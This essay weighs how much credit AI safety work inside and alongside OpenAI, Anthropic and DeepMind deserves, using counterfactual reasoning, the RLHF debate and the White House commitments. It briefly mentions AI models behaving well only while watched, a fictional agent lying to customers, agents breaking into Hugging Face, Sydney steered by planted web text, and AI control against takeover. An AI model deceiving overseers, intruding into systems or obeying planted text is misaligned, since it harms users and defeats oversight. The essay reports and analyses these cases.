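# How much credit AI safety engagement deserves for the behavior of frontier AI companies

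## What it means to credit safety engagement

Safety engagement is work by people concerned about AI risk inside, or in cooperation with, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have worked inside these companies for more than a decade, and others have advised or negotiated with them. The best-known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and concern about safety played some part in the founding of all three. Whether engagement deserves credit for how these companies behave depends on how they would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe that, so people who agree on everything the companies did can still disagree about the credit.

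The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it is to assign credit. In RLHF, people mark which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method makes a model follow instructions more reliably and lets the developer train out some harmful answers. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 for the sake of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work as a necessary first step, because researchers can hardly study the harder alignment problems before someone has built the basic solution. A commenter under the post objected that the work was neutral if other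 people would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it made the models more capable and easier to sell. The reply was that it matters whether something is done sooner and in a different way, and that one must weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall.

Christiano thought somebody was bound to develop RLHF sooner or later. The critic left that question open and argued that the work earned no credit either way. They disagreed less about whether the method was coming anyway than about what would follow in each case.

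### What the two camps infer

Reformists hold that engagement can improve safety at frontier AI companies enough to justify cooperating with them. Abolitionists hold that these companies should stop building frontier AI and that engagement mainly helps them continue. Few people call themselves either, but both lines of reasoning are easy to find in print.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, draws the reformist conclusion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the company's published safety framework with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than they would otherwise have been, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic (2026) likewise credits the framework with stronger safeguards. Karnofsky takes the episode as proof of concept, because a tool that changed a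 company's behavior once, on a harm he ranks below the worst, might do so again on a larger one.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen points out that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research it could commercialize, OpenAI took Microsoft as a partner, and Anthropic pitched investors on a model ten times more capable. He infers that competition shapes what these companies do, whatever their safety staff intend. He adds that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Ellen would therefore see a growing safety team as bad news where a reformist would welcome it, so counting safety staff will not settle their disagreement. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, replied that working at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best career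 step for some of its readers.

The two camps can also draw opposite lessons from a single event. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting frontier development, asked people to notice how often his cynicism proves right and to count only final outcomes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this remark and a reader's fair question about where he had called the policy empty in advance. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one participant argued that there had been less political appetite for conditional rules, which apply only when a model crosses some danger threshold, than for direct regulation of AI risk. Another granted that some of the framework's founding hopes now look untenable, but saw the same lack of political will as an even stronger reason to move away from "pause now" campaigns. How far either should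 have moved depends on Bayesian updating, the arithmetic of revising a belief on new evidence.

Many people fit neither camp. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) proposed a different division, between those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race. Several readers rejected it. One suggested a third group that wants resources for both strategies because it is deeply uncertain about each, and another called that group fake. Another reader had given up on the idea of building superintelligence before someone evil does, but also expected attempts to stop the race to fail, and was working on both sides of Tegmark's division.

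*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, and three complained that the safety community was too cozy with the big companies, but three also thought it a mistake to campaign for a pause. These counts are minimums, since the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Nobody took part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff tend to be among the most pessimistic. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the founding of the three companies to climate activists founding the three biggest oil companies. He still thought there must be a balance between pressure from inside and pressure from outside, but found it hard to tell which works. A commenter on Ellen's post would have felt better about a world without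 any of the three companies and suspected that the safety community had sped up AI considerably by helping to found them, but was "quite uncertain".

### The counterfactual effect

Let Y stand for some outcome at a company, such as whether it tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The effect of engagement on that outcome is

Effect = Y(with engagement) − Y(without engagement).

The second term is the baseline, which is what the company would have done without the engagement in question. If the company had safety staff, we can see what it did with them but not what it would have done without them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers get around it by randomly assigning a treatment to many patients and comparing averages, but nobody can randomly assign safety teams to a handful of frontier companies. Internal documents and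 interviews can only narrow the range of plausible baselines.

A company's past is also the wrong baseline. A company may add a misuse filter because of its safety staff, or because of customers, lawyers and fear of bad press. A before-and-after comparison credits engagement with the whole change, including any part due to commercial incentives.

Much confusion comes from leaving Y vague. Suppose a company installs a misuse filter in January 2025, and without its safety staff it would have installed the same filter in January 2027. If Y is whether the company ever installs the filter, the staff had no effect. If Y is whether the filter is running in January 2026, the staff are the reason it is. If Y is the number of months the filter has run by the end of 2027, the staff added 24 months (36 instead of 12). A critic who calls the filter inevitable and an employee who claims credit for it can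 both be right, because they define Y differently.

A good part of the argument over RLHF was similarly about units. A second critic, who thought most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, valued ChatGPT's effect at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found that implausible. But the critic was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which made the $10 billion a rise of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he would probably agree with that. He estimated that holding back the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. They still disagreed about how much harm each extra dollar did, and about whether ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF or because its chat window was free and simple.

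### Without whom?

"Without engagement" can describe at least three worlds. In one, no AI safety community ever existed. In another, the community exists, publishes and lobbies, but its members stay out of the companies. In a third, only one person or program is missing. RLHF is a good test case because whether a leading company would have released a chatbot trained on human preferences by the end of 2022 depends on which world is meant.

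Without a safety community, AI development would probably have differed in more than its timing. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a speculative essay about a world with no such community and no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In it, large language models are a dull product line at cloud providers, which leave guardrails to the customer and have little appetite for training on human preferences because it is expensive. Scaling comes years later, then accelerates on cheaper hardware with hardly anyone watching for danger. The essay warns that none of this is evidence, and rightly, because a writer with other assumptions could remove the same people and reach a calmer ending. It is useful because it exposes an assumption that critics often leave unstated, that removing the safety community would have bought more time and left everything else in place.

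It is unclear what would have happened if the community had stayed outside the companies. The second critic argued that RLHF was far from inevitable, because the only capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained by supervised learning, which means imitating good example dialogues, would have had a very similar effect. On his view, the chatbot would have arrived at about the same time, and preference training some time later. The answer also depends on who counts as part of the community. The critic believed that John Schulman, whose team apparently built ChatGPT, had safety motives of his own, and that a forceful argument about the commercial effects would have kept him off the work. If Schulman counts as part of the community, he too would have been absent from the companies in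 this scenario.

RLHF would probably still have been developed if only Christiano had been absent. Dario Amodei, then his manager, urged him to go straight to real human feedback when he was considering a synthetic version. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was keen to start with RLHF and was more convinced than Christiano that they should apply it to language models. Christiano's "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

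A group can have a large effect even if each member has a small one. If any one of ten researchers could have built the method alone, removing one changes nothing, but removing all ten may change a great deal. The right counterfactual therefore depends on the decision being made. Someone weighing a job offer needs to consider what would happen if she alone declined, while a movement deciding whether to send its members into these companies at all needs to consider what would happen if it kept them all out.

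One of Ellen's readers argued that if a safety-minded applicant turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still advertise its concern for safety nearly as well as before. Ellen replied that treating this only as an individual decision is limiting, and asked what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why. The replaceability argument is a serious objection to a lone refusal but a much weaker one to a coordinated refusal, because a public withdrawal by a whole community also changes what outsiders think of the company. Ellen gives no evidence, however, that such a withdrawal would slow any company down.

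### Policy, conduct and risk

Y could measure a change in a company's published policy, in its conduct (such as paying for a filter or holding back a model), or in the likelihood or severity of the harm people were worried about. People claiming credit can easily treat a new policy as if it were a reduction in risk.

A company can adopt a new policy without changing its conduct. David Krueger, another of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, makes a similar point about laws, using the example of speed limits, which everyone expects drivers to break to some extent. A company can also rewrite its own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's framework at first committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic moved away from that commitment in 2026. Companies can also change their conduct without publishing a policy, so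 counting policies will miss some of what insiders achieve.

Better conduct does not necessarily lower risk. Adam Gleave told the same interviewer that it is an open question whether a reasonably careful AI company is enough to prevent an AI takeover. Ben Cottier raised the possibility that regulation slows careful countries while reckless ones go ahead, and that one of the reckless countries then builds human-level AI first, and unsafely. The same could happen to a careful company among reckless ones. A safeguard that makes a product more useful or respectable can also bring in money that speeds up the next model, which was the complaint about RLHF.

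Some invented numbers show how quickly credit can shrink between a policy's adoption and its effect on risk. Suppose that engagement raises the chance that a company adopts a testing policy from 40 to 90 percent. Companies with such a policy test properly 60 percent of the time, and companies without one do so 50 percent of the time. The 50-point rise in the chance of adoption therefore raises the chance of proper testing by 5 points (half of the 10-point difference). If proper testing cuts the company's risk by a tenth, and the company accounts for a quarter of total risk, engagement has lowered total risk by 0.125 percent. If the same engagement also raises total risk by 0.2 percent by helping the company grow, its net effect is harmful, even though it did make the policy and proper testing more likely.

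People disagree about whether one part in 800 is worth having. Karnofsky aims to reduce risk on the margin and rejects the view that only dramatically better safety measures can avert disaster. To someone who holds that view, many small improvements add up to very little. Karnofsky also doubts that either version of Anthropic's framework could keep risks low as a voluntary measure, so even on his account, credit for the policy amounts to much less than credit for safety.

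### The order of the steps

An attribution should begin with an outcome that has a date and a unit, because whether it was coming anyway depends on both. The analyst then specifies who is missing from the comparison world and what those people do there instead. The next step is to estimate the baseline, first from the company's commercial incentives, then from companies with less safety involvement, and then from evidence left by the particular decision. Anyone who wants to generalize must also ask how the cases came to notice, since a collection of famous successes or famous betrayals will mislead even if each case has been studied carefully. The analyst should divide credit among insiders, regulators and customers only after estimating the total effect, which may be zero. Revising one's view of engagement as a whole comes last, because people who start there tend to choose, without noticing,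 a comparison world that suits the view they already hold.

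## What companies would have done anyway

A company that cared only about money would still pay for some safety work. One way to estimate the baseline is therefore to ask what companies would have done for commercial reasons alone, and to credit engagement only with what goes beyond that.

### What commercial interest pays for

Customers create much of the demand for safety work. A bank will not give its clients a chatbot that insults them, and a model that ignores instructions is a poor product whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk. Companies also protect their reputations. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls that OpenAI's early work on guardrails grew out of a wish to stop users of GPT-2 from generating pornography, including sexual material about children. He suggests "brand safety" as an uncharitable name for the field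 that followed. Security has a commercial motive as well. A trained frontier model is a file of numbers that is very expensive to produce, and a thief who copied the file could run the model or sell it.

Liability also gives companies a reason to invest in safety, but only against harms they can foresee. Econlib, an online economics library, points out that the threat of a lawsuit makes an employer care about workplace safety only if the employer anticipates the lawsuit. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers first breathed the dust, under a legal doctrine that no firm could have predicted, so tort law encourages precautions against sudden accidents much better than against slow diseases. Similarly, an AI company has a good legal motive to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice this year, but a poor one to study how a model several generations away might deceive its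 overseers. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability for a catastrophe would cost its shareholders no more than an ordinary bankruptcy.

All these motives lead a company to spend only in proportion to the losses it would bear itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. Commercial interest would then justify spending up to $1 billion on precautions. The baseline should therefore be high for product guardrails, lower for defenses against foreign intelligence services, and close to zero for research that becomes useful only after today's products are obsolete.

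*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, Manheim's imagined history of a world without a safety community, makes some good guesses about what companies would have done anyway. In the story, a telecom company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologizes, and vendors respond to incidents like this one by selling dashboards. They later market "variance control" where a real company would say "safety", and a few laboratories fund research into models that game their targets, because the downtime costs money. It is fiction, but the order of events is plausible, with companies discovering a problem after it has cost somebody money.

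Companies' current safety spending already includes part of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure, so it should not be used as the baseline. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety work that universities might once have done. Some of the people doing this work inside the companies took their jobs because they were worried about AI risk.

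### The commercial equilibrium

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, presents a simple model of these incentives. In the model, a company divides its money between safety and capabilities. Safety spending protects the brand and wards off lawsuits and regulation, but each additional dollar buys less protection. The company moves money into safety until the last dollar spent there earns as much as the last dollar spent on capabilities.

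The post states this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let T be the company's total budget, S its own safety spending, and x the value of similar safety work that outsiders supply. Let m_S and m_C be the commercial return on one more dollar of safety and of capabilities. The company chooses S so that

m_S(S + x) = m_C(T − S).

Now suppose a charity increases outside spending on safety. It takes some of the best opportunities, so the company's last safety dollar earns less than a dollar of capabilities work would, and the company moves money from safety to capabilities until the returns are equal again. If the return on capabilities hardly changes as money flows in, the company cuts its own safety spending by the full amount of the gift, and total safety spending stays the same. If the return on capabilities falls too, the company cuts by less, and total safety spending rises by part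 of the gift.

The same logic applies to employees. If someone who trains models not to take harmful actions had not taken the job, the company would have hired somebody else, so the post puts the counterfactual impact of that work at roughly zero. The impact may even be slightly negative, because if a gifted and committed person costs less than an equally competent replacement, the company probably spends most of the savings on developing AI faster. Published research has the same side effect at every company that uses it. The post gives this effect little weight because safety budgets are small, and adds that anyone who trusts a particular company with the money should count the savings as a benefit.

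The model assumes that managers know the commercial return on safety, when in practice they guess. If an insider convinces executives that a certain failure is more likely than they thought, their estimate of m_S changes and the company will want more safety than before. The model leaves out this kind of influence, which insiders say is a large part of what they do. It also assumes that the company can pay someone else to do the work. If only thirty people in the world can do a piece of research and all of them refuse to join, the company can't get it done no matter how much it spends. Finally, the model omits motives other than profit, though the post acknowledges that some companies may pay for a little protection against existential risk for its own sake.

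The model applies well to training an AI to refuse harmful requests, but hardly at all to research on verifying an international treaty, which has no customers. It also fits the present better than the past. According to the post, commercial demand for work relevant to existential risk was quite low until recently, so ignoring this equilibrium has led to few bad funding decisions so far. A safety researcher in 2017 was much less likely to be doing work her employer would have paid for anyway than a researcher with the same job title in 2026.

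### Ten researcher-years, seven of them replaced

Substitution occurs when one party's safety work replaces work that a company would otherwise have done or paid for itself. It reduces the credit that party can claim. Suppose outside researchers spend ten researcher-years testing whether a company's models can help attack computer networks, and the company would otherwise have funded seven researcher-years of the same testing. The outside researchers have added three researcher-years. If each researcher-year costs $500,000, their funder has paid $5 million for three extra years, or about $1.7 million each, and the company has $3.5 million to spend on something else.

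That calculation treats all researcher-years as equally valuable, but they may not be. The post argues that it matters whether safety staff care about existential risk, because those who don't may pursue whatever measurements look good and mask problems in a way that produces deceptive models. If a year's work by the outsiders counts as 1 toward preventing catastrophe, and a year's work by the people the company would have hired counts as q, the net addition becomes 10 − 7q.

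| Value of a company researcher-year (q) | What the company would have achieved alone | Net addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −0.2 | −1.4 | 11.4 |

If the company's own hires would have cared half as much and achieved half as much, the outsiders' contribution rises from 3 to 6.5. In the bottom row, the hires would have done harm by hiding signs of trouble. The top row is also possible, since employees can see unreleased models and change how the company trains them, which outsiders usually cannot do.

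The reformist case for taking an ordinary safety job rests mostly on the belief that whoever would otherwise have been hired would have achieved much less. That belief is reasonable for open-ended work, where a researcher decides which oddity to investigate and when a test has been passed. It is less convincing where a manager has set a target, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, because a worried employee and an indifferent one will both meet the target and stop. People who say a replacement would have achieved less are also usually judging their own work. They could support the claim by pointing to a problem they pursued that colleagues had been content to leave alone.

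### Effort that follows the incidents

The same post describes another equilibrium, which it presents as more important. Warning signs, meaning visible incidents in which AI systems misbehave, make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, which leads to more safety effort, including regulation. That effort reduces the number of warning signs, so awareness fades and effort falls back. Safety effort therefore settles at a level that seems adequate given the incidents people have seen. That level may be far from adequate to the real danger, for instance if models have learned to behave well only while somebody is watching.

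The commercial equilibrium concerns whether safety work would have happened anyway, but in the risk-awareness equilibrium, even work that nobody else would have done can have no long-run effect, because it leads others to do less. Suppose a charity pays for safety research that the company would never have funded, and the research prevents an embarrassing incident. Without that incident, the company and its regulators worry less and cut their own safety efforts by about as much as the charity added. The post's main evidence is that companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

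The post argues that the thermostat works only while AI systems are too weak to take over, because after that a safety failure would be a takeover rather than a warning. Someone who expects safety to be inadequate by then may hope for large but survivable incidents beforehand, since those could lead to a treaty. For that person, work that suppresses incidents today is harmful, but only slightly, because smaller incidents might come sooner and prompt the safety work that prevents the bigger ones. The post therefore suggests that companies should not yet deploy AI control, meaning measures to contain a model even if it is trying to cause damage, though it expresses uncertainty about when they should start.

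The weakest step is the claim that effort falls all the way back as awareness fades. Some effort lasts, because legislators rarely repeal a safety law after a few quiet years and research teams don't forget techniques. If effort rises after each incident and falls only part of the way back, preventing an incident still reduces later effort, but some of the good work done in the meantime survives. The argument also depends on frightened governments doing something useful, which the post describes only as "hopefully good". Some safety work, such as testing AI models for deception and publishing the results, creates warning signs without anyone getting hurt. The post's model is also hard to test. It predicts that companies will spend more after an incident, but it allows the response to be delayed and uneven, so a company that hasn't spent more may only be late.

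People who accept the general picture can still disagree widely about how much effort companies would end up making. In a debate with another alignment researcher, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive between 5 and 50 percent of total AI investment, depending on how severe the risk looked. His opponent expected 1 to 5 percent and doubted that money and time would produce useful research. Engagement could add a great deal to a baseline of 1 percent but little to one of 50 percent.

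### Whether RLHF was coming anyway

Judging the harm done by safety work, like judging its benefit, requires an estimate of what companies would have done without it. Christiano made this comparison when he answered the criticism that RLHF had helped commercialize AI. At the start of 2023, he thought RLHF mattered little to revenue, since supervised learning was nearly as good and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious faults. He expected it to matter more over time, but he also thought it was increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it anyway, meaning that several causes would each have been enough.

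Christiano also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, and investment would have risen later and faster from a lower starting point. People in the field call this kind of unused potential an overhang. He thought these effects would cancel most of the gain from slowing down. Critics also said that RLHF hides problems that need deeper fixes. Christiano replied that developers would otherwise have tried many other patches, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study.

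Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the critic who estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment. The figure began as a best guess, and he gave numbers to support it only when questioned. He put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and his $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought this share was reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years and had started a race between Google and Microsoft. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

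Christiano first objected that if one credited OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's money, Google's decisions and every other plausible cause on the same scale, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He later partly retracted this, because the variances of independent causes add up, and variance grows with the square of an effect. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². The correction does not affect his objection about replacement. He wanted to know how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long, because if somebody else would have launched such a product six months later, ChatGPT sped up investment without creating all of it.

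Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they agreed on the units. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, mainly because he thought this money would do three to five times as much as the average AI dollar to speed up its arrival. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone.

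The remaining dispute was about what companies would have used instead of RLHF. If supervised learning would have produced much the same chatbot, RLHF made little commercial difference, regardless of who invented it. Christiano cited comparisons in which an OpenAI model tuned by RLHF was only modestly better than its predecessor, which was tuned by supervised learning. Habryka pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot released in early 2023 that became notorious for hostile outbursts. He judged it commercially unviable, and relied on an outside observer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another participant noted that Sydney could search the web, and that users were planting text there to steer it.

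Sydney differed from ChatGPT in too many ways for the comparison to settle the matter. One commenter suggested that RLHF may improve the average answer only modestly but do much more to prevent the worst answers, which matter most to a company worried about its reputation. This suggestion fits both sets of facts. It would make RLHF commercially valuable, as Habryka says, and give every large company a reason to develop it, as Christiano says.

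Habryka had an answer to this as well. Before ChatGPT, people had told him that RLHF could not be much of a commercial bottleneck, or researchers focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. They weren't, and he thinks it turned out to be one. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, which helps his case. If nobody acts on a strong commercial motive for two years, the motive is weak evidence that someone was about to.

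### Who the someone else was

Ngo's evidence bears on both the substitute and the replacement. He cites InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF before ChatGPT, as evidence about the substitute. OpenAI reported that its labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If RLHF was worth a hundredfold increase in size, it was a substantial improvement.

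Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, told Ngo that the result probably reflects overfitting, because OpenAI had trained the model against labelers' judgments. Ngo finds this plausible but does not think it changes much. His argument also depends on a detail he added about the larger model. The sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Ngo adds in brackets, citing a figure in the paper, that it had been through supervised fine-tuning. A comparison with an untuned GPT-3 would show that some kind of tuning helps, which Christiano never denied, but not whether supervised learning could have been enough.

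Ngo's evidence about people is stronger. WebGPT was an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined for that reason. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and ChatGPT dropped the unreliable browsing.

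DeepMind is weaker evidence than it first appears that an independent competitor would have built the same thing. Geoffrey Irving, who led work on its RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI for safety reasons before moving to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the approach to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Former OpenAI staff, who also described their work as alignment, built Anthropic's early assistant. Ngo concludes that researchers at each company excused themselves by saying someone else would do it, and that this other person was usually a colleague from the same community with the same excuse.

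This greatly weakens Christiano's defense if it is meant to cover the whole safety community, but not if it covers only him. RLHF would still have arrived without him. If the whole community had stayed out of the companies, the most obvious people to replace him would have been missing too, and Hassabis's doubts suggest that DeepMind would have been slower to try the method, though nobody knows how much slower. Still, Ngo's evidence doesn't show that engineers with a purely commercial interest would have failed to find it once they were struggling to make a chatbot behave.

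Ngo is also persuasive about overhang arguments, which claim that going faster now means going slower later. We would normally expect people who start earlier to get further, and Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up AI research, which makes early progress compound. An overhang argument can override this expectation only if some other shortage will hold progress back later, so anyone who makes one should be able to name that shortage. Ngo finds that people used the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. The last candidate was the supply of computer chips, and he doubts that too, citing a figure that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

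### Did the safety community create the companies?

Christiano thought the more serious charge was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all. The charge also applies to founding the companies. Shane Legg was giving talks about the danger of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the lead author of an influential early paper on AI safety problems, drove the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the argument that alignment research needed stronger models. He then left to found Anthropic with colleagues. DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. By Ngo's account, it made no real push toward language models until Irving's arrival from OpenAI prompted one.

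Someone else might have built such systems without these people. Karen Hao, however, argues in *Empire of AI* that the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, and reports that Google's leaders resisted pooling their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo, who is critical of the companies' excuses, thinks she gives too little weight to the falling price of computing. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago a university could have trained a language model on a handful of processors. Somebody is likely to run an experiment that cheap before long, but spending billions to repeat it at scale is a much bigger step.

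Estimates of how much the community sped up AI vary widely. In one online discussion, a participant who was angry about the founding of the companies put the acceleration at about five years. Another gave an acceleration of more than a decade perhaps a 3 percent chance. A third argued that even a ten-year head start would eventually shrink to less than four years, because video games and other industries would have kept improving the hardware and latecomers would have caught up quickly. Manheim imagines a similar catch-up in his alternate history, where the computing power behind GPT-3.5 arrives only in 2025 but models at what he calls GPT-6 level follow in 2027. A reader of his essay guessed that a world without Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would have been only six months to a year behind ours by 2025, with less attention to the possibility of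 doom. Manheim replied that people too easily assume technology is predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which the world neglected for a couple of decades.

Estimates of the acceleration differ partly because people imagine removing different groups. Removing two writers is a smaller change than removing everyone they influenced, along with three companies. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about whether progress depends mainly on cheap hardware or on a few people willing to bet on an unfashionable idea, and we can't rerun history to find out. A plausible range for the acceleration is a few months to several years, which is too wide to support either the claim that engagement was obviously a disaster or the claim that it did no harm.

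### One standard for harms and benefits

Habryka's strongest complaint about the RLHF researchers was that they were inconsistent. They told him that their work made a difference to safety and might well not happen without them, but when he raised its commercial effects, some of them said that somebody else would have done it anyway. Critics can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by dismissing a company's misuse filters as something customers would have demanded and then blaming safety researchers for a chatbot that customers also wanted.

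Anyone who argues that the harms of engagement would have happened anyway must apply the same test to its benefits, and vice versa. This means imagining the same people absent over the same period in both cases, and requiring equally good evidence that others would have replaced them.

The rule allows different answers for the harm and the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety-minded researchers finish a training method 18 months before a commercial team would have, and that this brings powerful AI three weeks closer. A defender who says the commercial team was only two months behind cuts the harm to a ninth, or a little over two days, but also cuts the head start for studying the method's flaws from 18 months to two. If the gap is 18 months but nobody can usefully study the flaws until larger models appear in month 12, the research starts only six months earlier than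 it otherwise would have, while the commercial harm still runs for the full 18. If the commercial team would never have studied the flaws, the gain could be much larger than 18 months.

Christiano conceded something close to the month-12 case. The objection he found most compelling was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, because most of the research meant to build on it did not work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected the follow-up methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came. These points reduce the benefit of doing RLHF early without reducing its commercial effect, so they count against the work even if everything Christiano said about replacement is right.

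Reformists can also fairly argue that engagement may produce safety research that would not otherwise have been done, even when the harms of engagement would have happened anyway. Customers pay for capabilities but mostly not for research on catastrophic risk, so a company that loses its safety-minded staff will replace the engineers who improve its product sooner than the researchers who study how a future model might escape control. This argument is much stronger for the present than for 2019, when few people outside the community were betting on large language models and an engineer who left might have been hard to replace. One participant in the debate expects newcomers to safety work to speed up AI much less from now on, because companies no longer need persuading that very powerful AI is possible. Another replied that people who think for themselves about where AI is going still speed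 it up by working out what to build next, whereas most researchers follow prestige.

Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning when interested parties do it, because they can always find a comparison world that flatters them. The consistency rule limits that choice somewhat. A defender who excuses the early scaling of language models because others would have done it anyway can no longer claim full credit for guardrails that commercial developers would also have added. An abolitionist who blames the community for creating the companies must also credit it with the safety research that began earlier because those companies existed.

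## Comparing companies with more and less safety involvement

One way to estimate what companies would have done without their safety-motivated staff is to look at companies that have few such staff. This comparison at least starts from things that happened, whereas nobody can check a baseline reasoned from commercial incentives. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities and companies with hardly any safety-motivated staff do not, the staff may be the reason.

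How much this is worth depends on the stand-in. Call a company with high involvement H and one with low involvement L. The difference between them has two parts:

Y_H(with) − Y_L(without) = [Y_H(with) − Y_H(without)] + [Y_H(without) − Y_L(without)].

The first bracket is the effect of engagement at H. The second is the gap that would have existed even if H had employed no safety staff either. We observe only the sum, so anyone who reads it as the effect of engagement is assuming the second bracket is zero.

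### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed a year later. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

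*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which made 480 judgments. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

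| Signed | Scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Palantir 46.7, Cohere 43.3, Scale AI 40.0, Adobe 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | 13.3 |

The average over all 16 companies was 53.3 percent. (For Palantir and Scale AI, the paper's text gives 36.7 percent, but only the higher scores in its indicator table agree with its averages.)

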